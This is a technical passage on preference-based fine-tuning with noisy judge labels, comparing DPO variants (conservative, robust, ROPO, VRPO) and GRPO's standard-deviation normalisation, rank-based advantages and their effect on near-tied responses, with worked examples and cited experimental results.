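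With many verdicts on a pair, this weighting brings the policy to the recorded win rate and no further. Suppose p′ = 0.74 and the policy is at 0.9. Of every 100 labels, 26 favour y₂, of which 18 are flips and 8 correctly record a judge's preference for y₂. Each of these 26 labels has weight 0.9, so together they push the margin down with a total weight of 26 × 0.9 = 23.4. The 74 labels for y₁ have weight 0.1 each and push it up with a total of only 7.4. The margin falls until σ(m) = 0.74, where the two sides balance.

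They also do not increase the variance of the coefficient. Its two possible values, σ(m) − 1 and σ(m), differ by exactly 1 at any margin, so its variance stays at p′(1 − p′). The dominant labels do change, and in this example the 26 minority labels account for 97 per cent of the total squared coefficient.

Flipped labels are a problem because each pair has only one label. No other label on the pair can offset the error, and a policy with enough parameters can fit it. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) concludes that DPO tends to overfit mislabelled pairs and then makes strong updates on pairs that are merely ambiguous.

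However, a large weight on a pair does not guarantee that the model will learn to rank it as the label does. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) trained models of three sizes with DPO on a public dataset of dialogues. In a run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the model had initially ranked against the label switched to agree with it. Most of the drop in loss came from wider margins on pairs that already agreed with the label.

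This ranking must refer to the policy's raw probabilities, since all responses have equal implicit rewards at the start. A pair's implicit reward margin can therefore grow large without changing which response the policy ranks higher. Still, the result suggests that an isolated flipped label seldom reverses the policy's ranking of that pair before overfitting begins. Much of the harm is probably to other pairs, through shared parameters.

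### Measured costs

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled experiment on noise rates. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the ground truth to label pairs of responses from a model with 770 million parameters, then corrupted the labels at a chosen rate. They trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and measured how often the reward model scored its new responses above its responses from before preference training. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

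Below 30 per cent noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by fewer than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Later papers often quote only the second figure. Xu and colleagues, for instance, cite it without mentioning that it applies to very noisy data. Training still helped at 45 per cent noise, where the win rate stayed above one half, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

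From the calculation for a single pair, we would expect the signal to fall at an accelerating rate as ε rises. The squared signal, relative to clean labels, is (1 − 2ε)², which is 64 per cent at ε = 0.1, 36 per cent at 0.2, 16 per cent at 0.3 and 4 per cent at 0.4. Each increase of 0.1 removes a larger share of what remains, and beyond ε = 0.2 it removes more than half.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: flipping labels uniformly at random, drawing them from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and adding random errors to the reward model's scores. At the same overall noise rate, all three did similar harm. Dropping pairs on which the reward model's confidence was below 0.8 removed more than half of the data but still improved the policy under the last two kinds, which concentrate the errors on near-ties. The same filtering did not help with uniform flips.

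The filter had an advantage that no developer has, because its confidence came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels. More conventional safeguards did worse. Raising β, which holds the policy closer to the reference model, did not reduce the damage, and neither did increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They flipped a share of the labels at random and used a separate reward model to judge the resulting policies against one trained on the unflipped labels. Plain DPO won 45.9 per cent of the time with 10 per cent of labels flipped, 41.7 per cent with 20 and 34.5 per cent with 30. Gao and colleagues used a different opponent, so the two sets of win rates are not comparable, but in both studies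 the win rate fell faster as more labels were flipped.

The unflipped labels may also have contained errors. Luo and colleagues' method, which gives less weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts, won 52.8 per cent of comparisons with plain DPO even when no flips were added. Errors already in UltraFeedback could explain this, but so could a general benefit from gentler updates.

One verdict per pair is rarely enough to find and correct the flipped labels, which would be the simplest fix. Luo and colleagues prove that recovering every flip among n comparisons requires true score gaps of about log n. For a dataset of this size, that means gaps of nearly 10, or win probabilities above 0.9999.

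More data can compensate for noisy labels, at least when training a reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They made noiseless labels by always choosing the response with the higher score, and noisy labels by sampling from the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6 per cent of the labels.

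These labels don't count as flips here, because a judge with ε = 0 would also produce them if the true preferences followed the model. The figure implies that the better response had an average win probability of only about 0.66, so many of the pairs, all drawn from the same policy, must have been close.

Aouad and colleagues then used each small reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt, and recorded the highest gain in the large model's score. Without noise, this gain grew almost exactly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With noise, it followed the same trend less closely. The share of variation that the formula explained (R²) fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest reward model, and from 0.989 to 0.963 for one about three times the size. They did not test their largest model with noise.

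R² measures how closely the points follow a curve, not how high the curve lies, so these values don't show how much noise reduces the gain. The formula suggests that the reduction may be modest, because √log M grows slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M and noise is equivalent to losing five sixths of the comparisons, as in the example with p = 0.9, the gain at 300,000 comparisons falls by only about 7 per cent.

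The accompanying theorem is consistent with this result. Noise doesn't change the upper limit on the gain and lowers only the constant in the guaranteed gain. But in the proof, every response in a chosen set is compared with all the others, so errors average out for each response. In the experiment, each response took part in only one comparison, so the averaging had to happen inside the reward model. The experiment also involved no policy training, so it doesn't show that DPO or GRPO would be equally tolerant of a third of the labels being wrong.

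### When the preference model is wrong

Soft labels and repeated verdicts reduce the verdict variance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which aims to reduce the sampling variance instead. VRPO is meant for cases where the Bradley–Terry model can't describe the judge's preferences, for example because they form cycles.

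VRPO first trains an auxiliary preference model that is larger or more flexible than the one built into DPO. It then adds two terms to the usual loss:

usual loss on the recorded labels
− loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the same pairs
+ loss that the auxiliary model predicts for fresh pairs from the reference policy.

If the reference policy also produced the training pairs, the two added terms cancel on average, even when the auxiliary model is poor. When the model is good, subtracting its prediction removes most of the variation between training pairs, and the average over fresh pairs adds back a steadier estimate of what was subtracted. The remaining variance comes mainly from noise in the verdicts.

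Ye and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance of the estimated parameters, and that the reduction depends on how much the average gradient varies between pairs. If the policy's own model is correct, the reduction is zero in large samples. This follows from the variance split, because a correct model reaches σ(m) = p′ on every pair, which leaves no sampling variance to remove. A wrong model ends up too confident on some pairs and not confident enough on others, so its estimate depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

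The VRPO paper also shows how lower variance improves the policy. The policy's expected shortfall in reward consists of a fixed amount due to a misspecified model, an amount that grows with the variance of the estimate, and smaller terms. VRPO reduces the second amount but not the first.

In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the dialogue dataset, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's in 78 to 81 per cent of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. The gains on Reddit summaries were modest. Ye and colleagues suspect that the reference policy there was a poor match for the source of the training pairs, because it had been trained only on summaries that people preferred.

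Lower variance may not fully explain the large gain on dialogue. VRPO also learns from fresh responses and from a second, more flexible model, and DPO uses neither. In a synthetic test where the Bradley–Terry model was correct by construction, VRPO beat DPO even with an auxiliary model built from DPO's own rewards, although in theory the two should not differ in large samples. Ye and colleagues attribute this to DPO's poor estimates of the preference probabilities.

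VRPO does not correct flipped labels either. It treats the recorded win rate as the true one, so a pair with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2 still enters the estimate as 0.74.

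## Why normalised and rank-based updates overreact to near-ties

A hard label is the same for a narrow win as for a clear one. Numerical scores could avoid this problem. If a judge gives four responses almost the same score, a rule that uses the scores directly makes almost no update, which is appropriate because the group contains hardly any information about quality. GRPO loses this property because it rescales every group to the same spread, and the rank-based rule loses it because it assigns every group the same set of advantages. Among nearly tied responses, most of the difference in scores comes from the judge's errors, and both rules turn those errors into updates of ordinary size.

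### How the division amplifies noise

Write each reward as R_i = q_i + e_i, where q_i is the true quality of response i and e_i is the judge's error, with mean zero and variance τ². If the errors are independent, the expected variance of the rewards within a group of G responses is

Var(q) + τ² (G − 1)/G.

GRPO divides by the square root of the group's actual variance. When the responses differ a lot, Var(q) dominates, and the standard deviation mostly reflects quality. As the responses approach a tie, Var(q) goes to zero while the noise term stays the same, so the standard deviation measures the judge's noise. Dividing the noise by its own size produces advantages of around 1.

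Suppose four equally good responses receive rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.0071, so the GRPO advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 would give the same advantages. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, would give the outer responses ±0.01 in the first group and ±0.5 in the second. Developers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 0.0001 only lowers the first group's top advantage from 1.41 to 1.39. The Pref-GRPO paper, which proposes using win rates within the group as rewards, calls this inflated advantage an "illusory advantage".

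The table compares the four responses to the sky question with four near-tied ones. In both cases the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| | Sky responses | Near-tied responses |
|---|---|---|
| True qualities | 1.2, 0.1, −0.1, −1.2 | 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, −0.02 |
| Reward variance due to quality | 0.725 | 0.00025 |
| Reward variance due to noise | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Share due to noise | 1% | 97% |
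| Mean squared advantage, Dr. GRPO | 0.73 | 0.008 |
| Mean squared advantage, GRPO | 1 | 1 |

Real judges can be noisier than this relative to the gaps they have to detect. With the score noise Yagubyan measured, about 85 per cent of the expected variance between two answers would be noise, even for the judge with the larger average gap.

For a single prompt, the division doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise, because it multiplies both by the same number. With or without the division, the squared error that judge noise adds to the gradient, relative to the squared signal, is roughly proportional to τ²/Var(q), where Var(q) is the variance in true quality. If the amount of judge noise is fixed, halving the differences between the responses quadruples this relative error. The division does change the prompt's weight in the batch. It multiplies the rewards by about 1.2 for the sky responses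 and by about 11 for the near-tied ones, so the least informative prompts get the largest multiplier.

Suppose half the prompts in a batch produce near-ties with almost no signal, and the other half produce clear differences. Under GRPO, both halves add about the same variance, since Choi and colleagues prove that the variance depends on the mean squared advantage. The near-tied half therefore halves the average gradient without reducing the variance per prompt. Relative to the squared length of the average gradient, its variance is twice what it would be if the developer had dropped the near-tied prompts. Dr. GRPO gets nearly the same benefit as dropping them, because it gives them advantages close to zero.

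### Evidence from training runs

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied prompts with little reward variance in tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, mathematics and navigation. For centred rewards without the division, they give an upper limit on the part of the gradient that comes from the rewards:

‖g(x)‖ ≤ C · √Var(R | x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of a group's policy gradient is at most C times the standard deviation of its rewards, where C is the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π over the group. The gradient must therefore be small when all the rewards are close together. GRPO divides the advantages by that standard deviation, which leaves a limit of C for every prompt, so a near-tied group can produce as large a gradient as any other.

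They also sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The part due to rewards grew steadily with the variance, while the part due to the KL penalty and a similar term that keeps outputs varied was the same size in all six groups. The paper describes the reward gradient in the lowest group as nearly vanishing in one place and as substantial in another, so it is unclear how much noise remains there. The training results are clearer. Across four runs, each restricted to one quarter of the prompts, performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

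On this basis, Wang and colleagues propose a filter that ranks prompts by reward variance after the policy has generated its responses. It keeps the highest-ranked prompts until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90 per cent. In a three-billion-parameter model, the filter raised the peak success rate, averaged over four tasks, by 3.7 percentage points for GRPO and by 0.8 for Dr. GRPO. The calculation above predicts this pattern, since Dr. GRPO already gives low-variance prompts little weight. But the filter also added 6.9 points to proximal policy optimization, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so the division can't be the only reason the filter helps.

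This kind of filter also works only if reward variance reflects real differences between responses. In the FrozenLake task, an agent crosses slippery ice and sometimes slides in a random direction. The filter helped when up to half of the movement was random, but its advantage disappeared at 80 to 100 per cent, where high variance mostly reflected luck. A noisy judge could cause the same failure if its errors are larger on some prompts than on others, because the filter would tend to keep the prompts with the largest errors. None of these experiments used a judge, as the rewards came from the tasks themselves.

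Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did use a learned reward model in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They dropped the division because it "amplifies the noise in dense rewards", meaning rewards that can take many values. They trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses per prompt. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, their method won 55.2 per cent of comparisons with the smaller model, against 48.7 per cent for standard GRPO, and 80.4 per cent against 73.3 per cent with the larger one. However, the method also multiplied each reward by a measure of how much the response differed from the rest of its group, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from removing the division.

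Their measurements also suggest that near-ties become more common during training. Standard GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers on a diversity benchmark from 5.28 to 2.08 for the smaller model and from 2.95 to 2.31 for the larger one. Responses that mean the same thing usually deserve similar rewards, so a policy that repeats itself will produce more groups in which the judge's errors determine the order.

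### Two responses

With two responses, normalisation keeps only the sign of the gap between their rewards, as Vojnovic and Yun showed. Each reward lies half the gap from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 1.

Losing the distances can even turn the average update in the wrong direction. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can't happen for a single prompt with 0/1 rewards, where the expected normalised gradient differs in length from the gradient of expected accuracy but points the same way. The paper also shows that this result doesn't extend to rewards in general.

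Suppose the policy explains the sky to a child in one of two styles. A plain explanation always earns a reward of 0.50. An analogy earns 0.51 six times in ten and 0 the other four times, when it misleads the child. The analogy averages only 0.31, but it wins 60 per cent of the time when paired with a plain explanation. Pairs of the same style have no net effect on the choice of style, because their advantages of +1 and −1 cancel. GRPO with groups of two therefore trains the policy towards the analogy, the worse choice, while Dr. GRPO trains it towards the plain explanation. The judge makes no errors in this example, so the harm comes entirely from treating a gap of 0.01 like a gap of 0.50.

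### Evenly spaced ranks

Ranks extend this treatment to larger groups. The rank-based advantage of Choi and colleagues can be rewritten, when no rewards are equal, as

A_i = 2/(G − 1) · Σ sign(R_i − R_j), summed over all j ≠ i.

Each term in the sum is a hard label, +1 or −1, so the advantage averages the hard labels from every comparison in the group, which limits its size. The rank-based maximum is 2 for any group size. In GRPO, a single response whose reward differs from an otherwise tied group gets an advantage of √(G − 1) in absolute value, which is 2.6 in a group of eight and 3.9 in a group of 16.

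Ranking four responses on a scale from −1 to 1 always gives them advantages of +1, +⅓, −⅓ and −1. If the responses are equally good and the judge's errors decide their order, all 24 orders are equally likely. Each response's advantage then averages zero, but the individual updates are as large as for four responses of very different quality.

Ranks also react to near-ties that GRPO handles well. Suppose three of the explanations are equally good and the fourth is false.

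| Response | Reward | Dr. GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage | Rank-based advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 2 |
| Good | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Good | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.56 | −0.67 |
| False | −1.00 | −1.13 | −1.73 | −2 |

The false response gives the group a large standard deviation, so GRPO treats the three good ones almost alike. The rank-based rule makes one of the good responses less likely, and the judge's errors determine which. Over many draws the good responses average +0.67, so the average update is in the right direction, but each update contains a large random part. GRPO overreacts when all the scores in a group are close together, whereas the rank-based rule overreacts whenever any two scores are close.

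Ranks do protect against a reward model that orders responses correctly but gets the distances between them wrong. In the sky example, replacing each score s with e^s stretches the top of the scale but leaves the order unchanged. The GRPO advantage of response B changes from +0.12 to −0.26, because A's inflated score raises the mean above B's. The rank-based advantages do not change. Ranks are the better choice if errors in distance are common and errors in order are rare.

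Choi and colleagues make that assumption explicitly. They say their method amplifies small but reliable differences, and contrast it with methods that filter out prompts with little reward variance. Their advice for these prompts is therefore the opposite of that in *RAGEN-2*. Which advice is right depends on how often the judge orders near-ties correctly. If it picks the better of two close responses 55% of the time, its ±1 verdicts have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, so the ranks mostly amplify noise.

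Their experiments support using ranks, but don't settle this point. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts or on general chat, with 128 prompts per step and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In the three configurations they plot, the rank-trained policy earned higher rewards than GRPO throughout, and a language-model judge preferred its responses at all or most of the matched training steps. It reached GRPO's final validation reward at step 100 with the largest model, 175 with the middle one and 250 with the smallest. At each of those steps, it won 52 per cent of comparisons with the final GRPO policy.

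A 52 per cent win rate means roughly equal quality, so the main result is faster training. The rank-based rule also takes longer steps, which could explain the speedup. Running GRPO with all advantages multiplied by 1.3 would show whether the benefit comes from using ranks or from the longer steps.

Unlike a judge that samples its verdicts, a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors on near-ties may follow a pattern. If four explanations are equally good and the model adds 0.001 for each extra sentence, ranking turns that tiny preference into advantages from +2 for the longest to −2 for the shortest. GRPO's normalisation also inflates the preference when the whole group is equally good.

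### A test on jokes

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, compared ranks directly with normalised scores. They generated 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts and had a 70-billion-parameter language model compare them in pairs to rate each one. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the jokes, with weights based on either the normalised ratings or evenly spaced ranks between −1 and 1.

On 50 news headlines, the model trained with ranks had an Elo rating of 955 and the one trained with normalised ratings had 1,094. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 139-point gap means the higher-rated model is expected to win about 69 per cent of comparisons. The starting model, which had only learned to imitate the best jokes, did better than both, at 1,145. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that ranks discard useful information about how much better one joke is than another.

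That explanation fits the near-tie problem. In a set of 24 jokes, many are likely to be of middling quality, and evenly spaced ranks put as much distance between two neighbours in this group as between the best joke and the runner-up. But the effect didn't carry over to models that also learned to write out their reasoning before the joke. Those models were rated 950 with ranks and 957 without, a difference well within the margin of error.

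The experiment also differed from ordinary GRPO in ways that limit what it can show about ranks. The jokes were fixed in advance, and each had a positive weight proportional to e^A, where A is its advantage, so training never directly pushed down a bad joke. These weights depend on the scale of the advantages as well as their spacing. The normalised ratings had a standard deviation of 1, while the ranks had a standard deviation of 0.6, so the ranks gave the best jokes less emphasis. With ranks, the top joke received only about 2.3 times the weight it would have had if all 24 jokes had counted equally. Multiplying the ranks by 1.66 before computing the weights would have separated the effect of spacing from that of scale.

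### Why 0/1 rewards are less exposed

The amplification depends on how small a group's standard deviation can get. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is either zero, in which case there is no update, or well above zero. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that it is at least 0.24 for a group of up to 16 responses with mixed outcomes. This minimum occurs when one response out of 16 differs from the rest, which gives √(1/16 × 15/16). The maximum is 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation can give one mixed group at most about twice the multiplier of another. For groups of eight, the ratio is at most 1.51. The limit weakens as groups grow because the minimum standard deviation falls, reaching 0.12 for 64 responses.

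Rewards on a continuous scale have no such minimum. Wei and colleagues measured the spread in two simulated control tasks, where small networks learned to balance a pendulum or make a two-legged figure run. They calculated the ratio of a high group standard deviation (the 95th percentile) to a low one (the 5th). In the running task, and in the pendulum task with 200 actions, this ratio was at most about 3, and dividing by the standard deviation made almost no difference to the final score. In the pendulum task with 25 actions, the ratio grew from 22 to 657 during training, and GRPO with the division did worse than GRPO without it.

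With five actions the ratio reached 300,000, but the division did no harm because even the smallest batches were enough to learn the task almost perfectly, so the extra variance hardly mattered. Unequal standard deviations can therefore be harmful, but the damage also depends on how much noise the training can tolerate. These tasks had exact rewards, so the experiments tested unequal weights without any judge error.

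A limit on the multiplier doesn't prevent errors in the 0/1 rewards. Suppose all eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct and the judge marks each one wrong with probability 0.1. The group should produce no update, but in 57 per cent of cases the judge will mark at least one response wrong. If it marks exactly one wrong, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these values three times as large as they would otherwise be (−0.88 and +0.13). Noise-corrected versions of GRPO try to remove the error on average by adjusting for the judge's error rate.

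### When a softer reward is less stable

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that averaging several people's opinions can increase noise rather than reduce it when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. They trained language models to answer Reddit users' requests for recommendations, such as for a certain kind of film, with a list of 20 titles. In their main dataset, about five people on average had replied to each request, and most titles had been suggested by only one person.

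The existing method, Rank-GRPO, draws one of these people at random. A title earns a reward of 1 if that person suggested it and 0 otherwise, and the method compares eight lists position by position. "Rank" here means a title's position in the list, and the advantages still come from normalised rewards. The choice of person accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the advantages. Drawing a person at random affects the gradient in the same way as a noisy judge, even though people who suggest different films aren't making mistakes.

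One possible remedy is to use the share of people who suggested the title as the reward, much like replacing a hard label with a soft one. Li and colleagues prove that if the divisor is fixed, this leaves the average update unchanged and removes the variance due to the choice of person. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which isn't fixed. Suppose 40 people replied and only one of the eight lists contains a suggested title at a given position. That list's reward is 1/40 if one person suggested the title and 1 if all 40 did, while the other seven lists get 0. Its advantage is 2.65 in both cases, because the standard deviation is also 40 times larger when everyone suggested the title.

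In one run with the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, training with the averaged reward diverged. The KL divergence from the reference policy had risen from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. With a two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the same reward performed as well as the method that Li and colleagues recommend when the training also controlled the length of the lists. The two runs differed in both the model and the length control, so dividing by the standard deviation may not have been the only cause of the failure. Training with the averaged reward also kept improving when Li and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, though dividing by each group's standard deviation gave better results with the Qwen model. They describe the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

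The recommended reward goes back to 0 and 1, with a title scoring 1 if anyone suggested it. This keeps the standard deviation away from zero but gives a title suggested by one person the same reward as a unanimous choice. In ten combinations of model and dataset, training with this reward matched the performance of 2,000 Rank-GRPO steps in 25 to 53 per cent as many steps.

They also tested keeping the averaging but doing it after the division. The method computes the normalised advantages of the eight lists for each person, then averages them over everyone who replied. In the example with 40 people, a title that one person suggested now gets 2.65/40, or 0.07, while a unanimous choice still gets 2.65. This raised recall, the share of people's suggestions that appear in the model's list, by 0.93 points over Rank-GRPO in three runs.

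The order of averaging and normalising also matters when a judge scores each response in a tied group k times. If the developer averages the scores first, the noise and the standard deviation shrink together, so the mean squared advantage stays at 1 for any k. If the developer normalises each round of scores and then averages the advantages, the mean square falls to 1/k.

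## Uniform label smoothing and correction for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the judge errs, perhaps because experts have checked a sample of its verdicts, two variants of DPO can use this error rate to adjust the labels. Conservative DPO moves every label towards ½, while robust DPO moves every label away from it. At the start of training, both adjustments only rescale the gradient, so neither makes the right direction easier to find. The variants differ in how large a margin the policy ends up with.

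### Opposite treatments of the same error rate

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It computes the DPO loss L once with the recorded label ℓ and once with the label reversed, then mixes the two:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) L(ℓ) + ε L(1 − ℓ).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) L(ℓ) − ε L(1 − ℓ)] / (1 − 2ε).

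Because the DPO loss is linear in the label, each variant is the same as ordinary DPO with a changed label:

smoothed label = ε + (1 − 2ε)ℓ

debiased label = (ℓ − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Conservative DPO is therefore label smoothing. With ε = 0.2, it turns the labels 1 and 0 into 0.8 and 0.2, whereas robust DPO turns them into 1.33 and −0.33. Those last two values can't be probabilities, but they average to the true win probability p. Flips change a win rate according to the same formula as smoothing, and the debiasing formula is its inverse. So robust DPO undoes the flips on average, while conservative DPO in effect applies them a second time.

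A loss can also account for ε without changing the labels. If the policy's own estimate is σ(m) and the judge flips a share ε of verdicts, the recorded verdict should favour y₁ with probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m)). The exact loss for this kind of noise is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded verdict, and Chowdhury and colleagues derive the conservative loss as an upper bound on it. They set the exact loss aside because its average differs from the clean DPO loss, and their experiments don't include it. It still reaches its minimum at the right margin, where σ(m) = p, and it gives less weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts. With ε = 0.2 and a policy estimate of 0.9, a label for y₂ has a weight of 0.21, compared with 0.9 in DPO.

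### Variance and signal

At a given margin, the gradient coefficient varies only with the label. Smoothing multiplies the distance between the two possible labels by 1 − 2ε, so it multiplies the verdict variance by (1 − 2ε)². Debiasing divides the variance by the same factor. At ε = 0.2, smoothing multiplies the variance by 0.36 and debiasing multiplies it by 2.78.

The signal at zero margin also scales by 1 − 2ε or its inverse. The table continues the example of a pair with p = 0.9 and a judge with ε = 0.2.

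| Labels | Average label | Signal at zero margin | Variance | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 2.20 |
| Flipped, plain DPO | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| Flipped, conservative DPO | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Flipped, robust DPO | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 2.20 |

The squared signal divided by the variance is 0.30 for all three kinds of flipped labels, so the developer needs 334 verdicts to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the signal, with or without either change. Smoothing lowers the gradient variance, but at the start of training a lower learning rate would lower it just as well.

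Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight of every recorded label, while conservative DPO subtracts ε, and conclude that robust DPO moves faster in the right direction on average. But at zero margin, multiplying ordinary DPO's learning rate by 1/(1 − 2ε) would produce the same speed and the same extra noise. An optimiser such as Adam, which divides each update by the size of recent gradients, would cancel most of the difference.

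They also prove an upper bound on the policy's shortfall in expected reward. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so the same guarantee requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. The factor of 2.8 matches the near-tie considered earlier but is too low for the clear pair, because the bound doesn't account for how little clean verdicts on a clear pair vary. The result assumes independent flips with a known rate, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a starting policy whose responses cover the relevant range of features.

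### Where the gradient vanishes

Unlike a lower learning rate, smoothing gives a finite target margin to pairs that plain DPO would push apart without limit. If y₁ always wins and the labels are clean, setting ε to 0.1 makes the smoothed label 0.9, so the gradient reaches zero at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. With ε = 0.2, it reaches zero at log 4, or about 1.4. Smoothing also limits how far the policy can overfit a flipped label. With ε = 0.1, such a label can pull the margin no lower than about −2.2.

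Robust DPO does the reverse on such a pair. With ε = 0.1 the label 1 becomes 1.125, so the coefficient stays below −0.125 however wide the margin grows, and the loss has no lower bound. Debiasing relies on correct and flipped labels offsetting one another, which requires either repeated verdicts on a pair or many pairs that share parameters. In their proof, Chowdhury and colleagues keep margins from growing without limit by bounding the size of the parameters. In practice a developer would have to stop training before the margins grow too large.

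A uniform target also does not depend on how close the two responses in a pair are. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 sets a target margin of 2.2 for every consistently labelled pair. The scores of the sky responses give a correct margin of 2.4 between A and D but only 0.2 between B and C.

### Tests of robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO on film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, completed the openings of IMDb reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, scoring positive reviews higher. They formed six pairs from every four completions, discarded pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, and trained on 10,000 of the rest after flipping each label with probability 0.4.

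After 1,000 steps, plain DPO had an average reward of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. Plain DPO was also unstable, dropping to 0.72 at step 400. The conditions suited the correction. The flips were independent, the experimenters had chosen a single flip rate, and the filter had removed the pairs closest to a tie. The run also made only 1.6 passes over the data, so the policy had little time to fit individual flips.

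Smoothing did better when Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to a separate reward model and then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization. The average reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.94 with the debiased loss. Smoothing therefore helped in this pipeline but hurt in the other, although the task and noise rate were the same. They don't discuss this difference. One possible reason is that the policy is trained on the reward model's scores only after the reward model has finished training, so smaller gaps between those scores matter less than a smaller margin in the policy.

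Their other experiment used Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, whose error rate is unknown. They measured how much training raised the policy's win rate against the responses that people had preferred. With Llama 2 7B, the rise was 45.8 per cent for plain DPO, 39.2 for conservative DPO and 51.2 for robust DPO. The three methods ranked in the same order with GPT-2 Large. Both variants used ε = 0.1, the value that had worked best for robust DPO, so ε was not tuned for conservative DPO.

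### Losses that need no error rate

Some losses resist flips without an estimate of ε. Consider the loss σ(−m), where m is the margin in favour of the recorded winner. The losses for a label and its reverse always sum to 1, because σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1. On a pair with recorded win rate p′, the average loss is

p′ − (2p′ − 1)σ(m),

with m now the margin in favour of y₁. Symmetric flips multiply 2p′ − 1 by 1 − 2ε and leave its sign alone, so the loss has the same minimum with and without noise. Symmetric preference optimization (SymPO) builds on losses with this property.

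The minimum, however, lies at an infinite margin for any pair whose win probability is above ½. A model trained with such a loss learns which response is better but not how much better, because a 55 per cent preference and a certain one have the same optimal margin. This limitation comes from working without ε, since the strength of the true preference can't be determined from the recorded win rate alone.

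*ROPO* combines this loss with DPO's, giving the symmetric part α times the weight of the DPO part, with α = 14 in the main experiments. If the policy orders a pair correctly with probability 0.9, a flipped label then has a gradient weight of 0.54 and a correct one 0.34, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 in DPO.

*ROPO* proves noise tolerance only for the symmetric part of the loss. With the full loss, the example pair with p = 0.9 ends at σ(m) = 0.99 with clean labels and 0.97 when ε is 0.2, so the flips still have a small effect. Both values overstate the true preference, and so does the value for a pair with p = 0.55 and clean labels, which ends at 0.79.

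ROPO also tries to remove wrong labels by alternating between training the policy and dropping the 20 per cent of pairs with the highest loss. In a test with Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries, 60 per cent of the dropped pairs had flipped labels, compared with about 34 per cent when pairs were ranked by DPO's loss. The other 40 per cent had kept their original labels, so the filter also discards a good deal of useful data. To compensate, ROPO samples new responses from the policy to the dropped prompts and adds pairs in which a response from the dataset is preferred to a sampled one.

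The following table gives win rates in per cent after the experimenters flipped 40 per cent of the labels. GPT-4 compared each response with one from an older OpenAI model for the two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca, and with the response that people had preferred for summaries.

| Model and dataset | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
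| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 65.8 | 62.1 | 66.3 | 74.0 |
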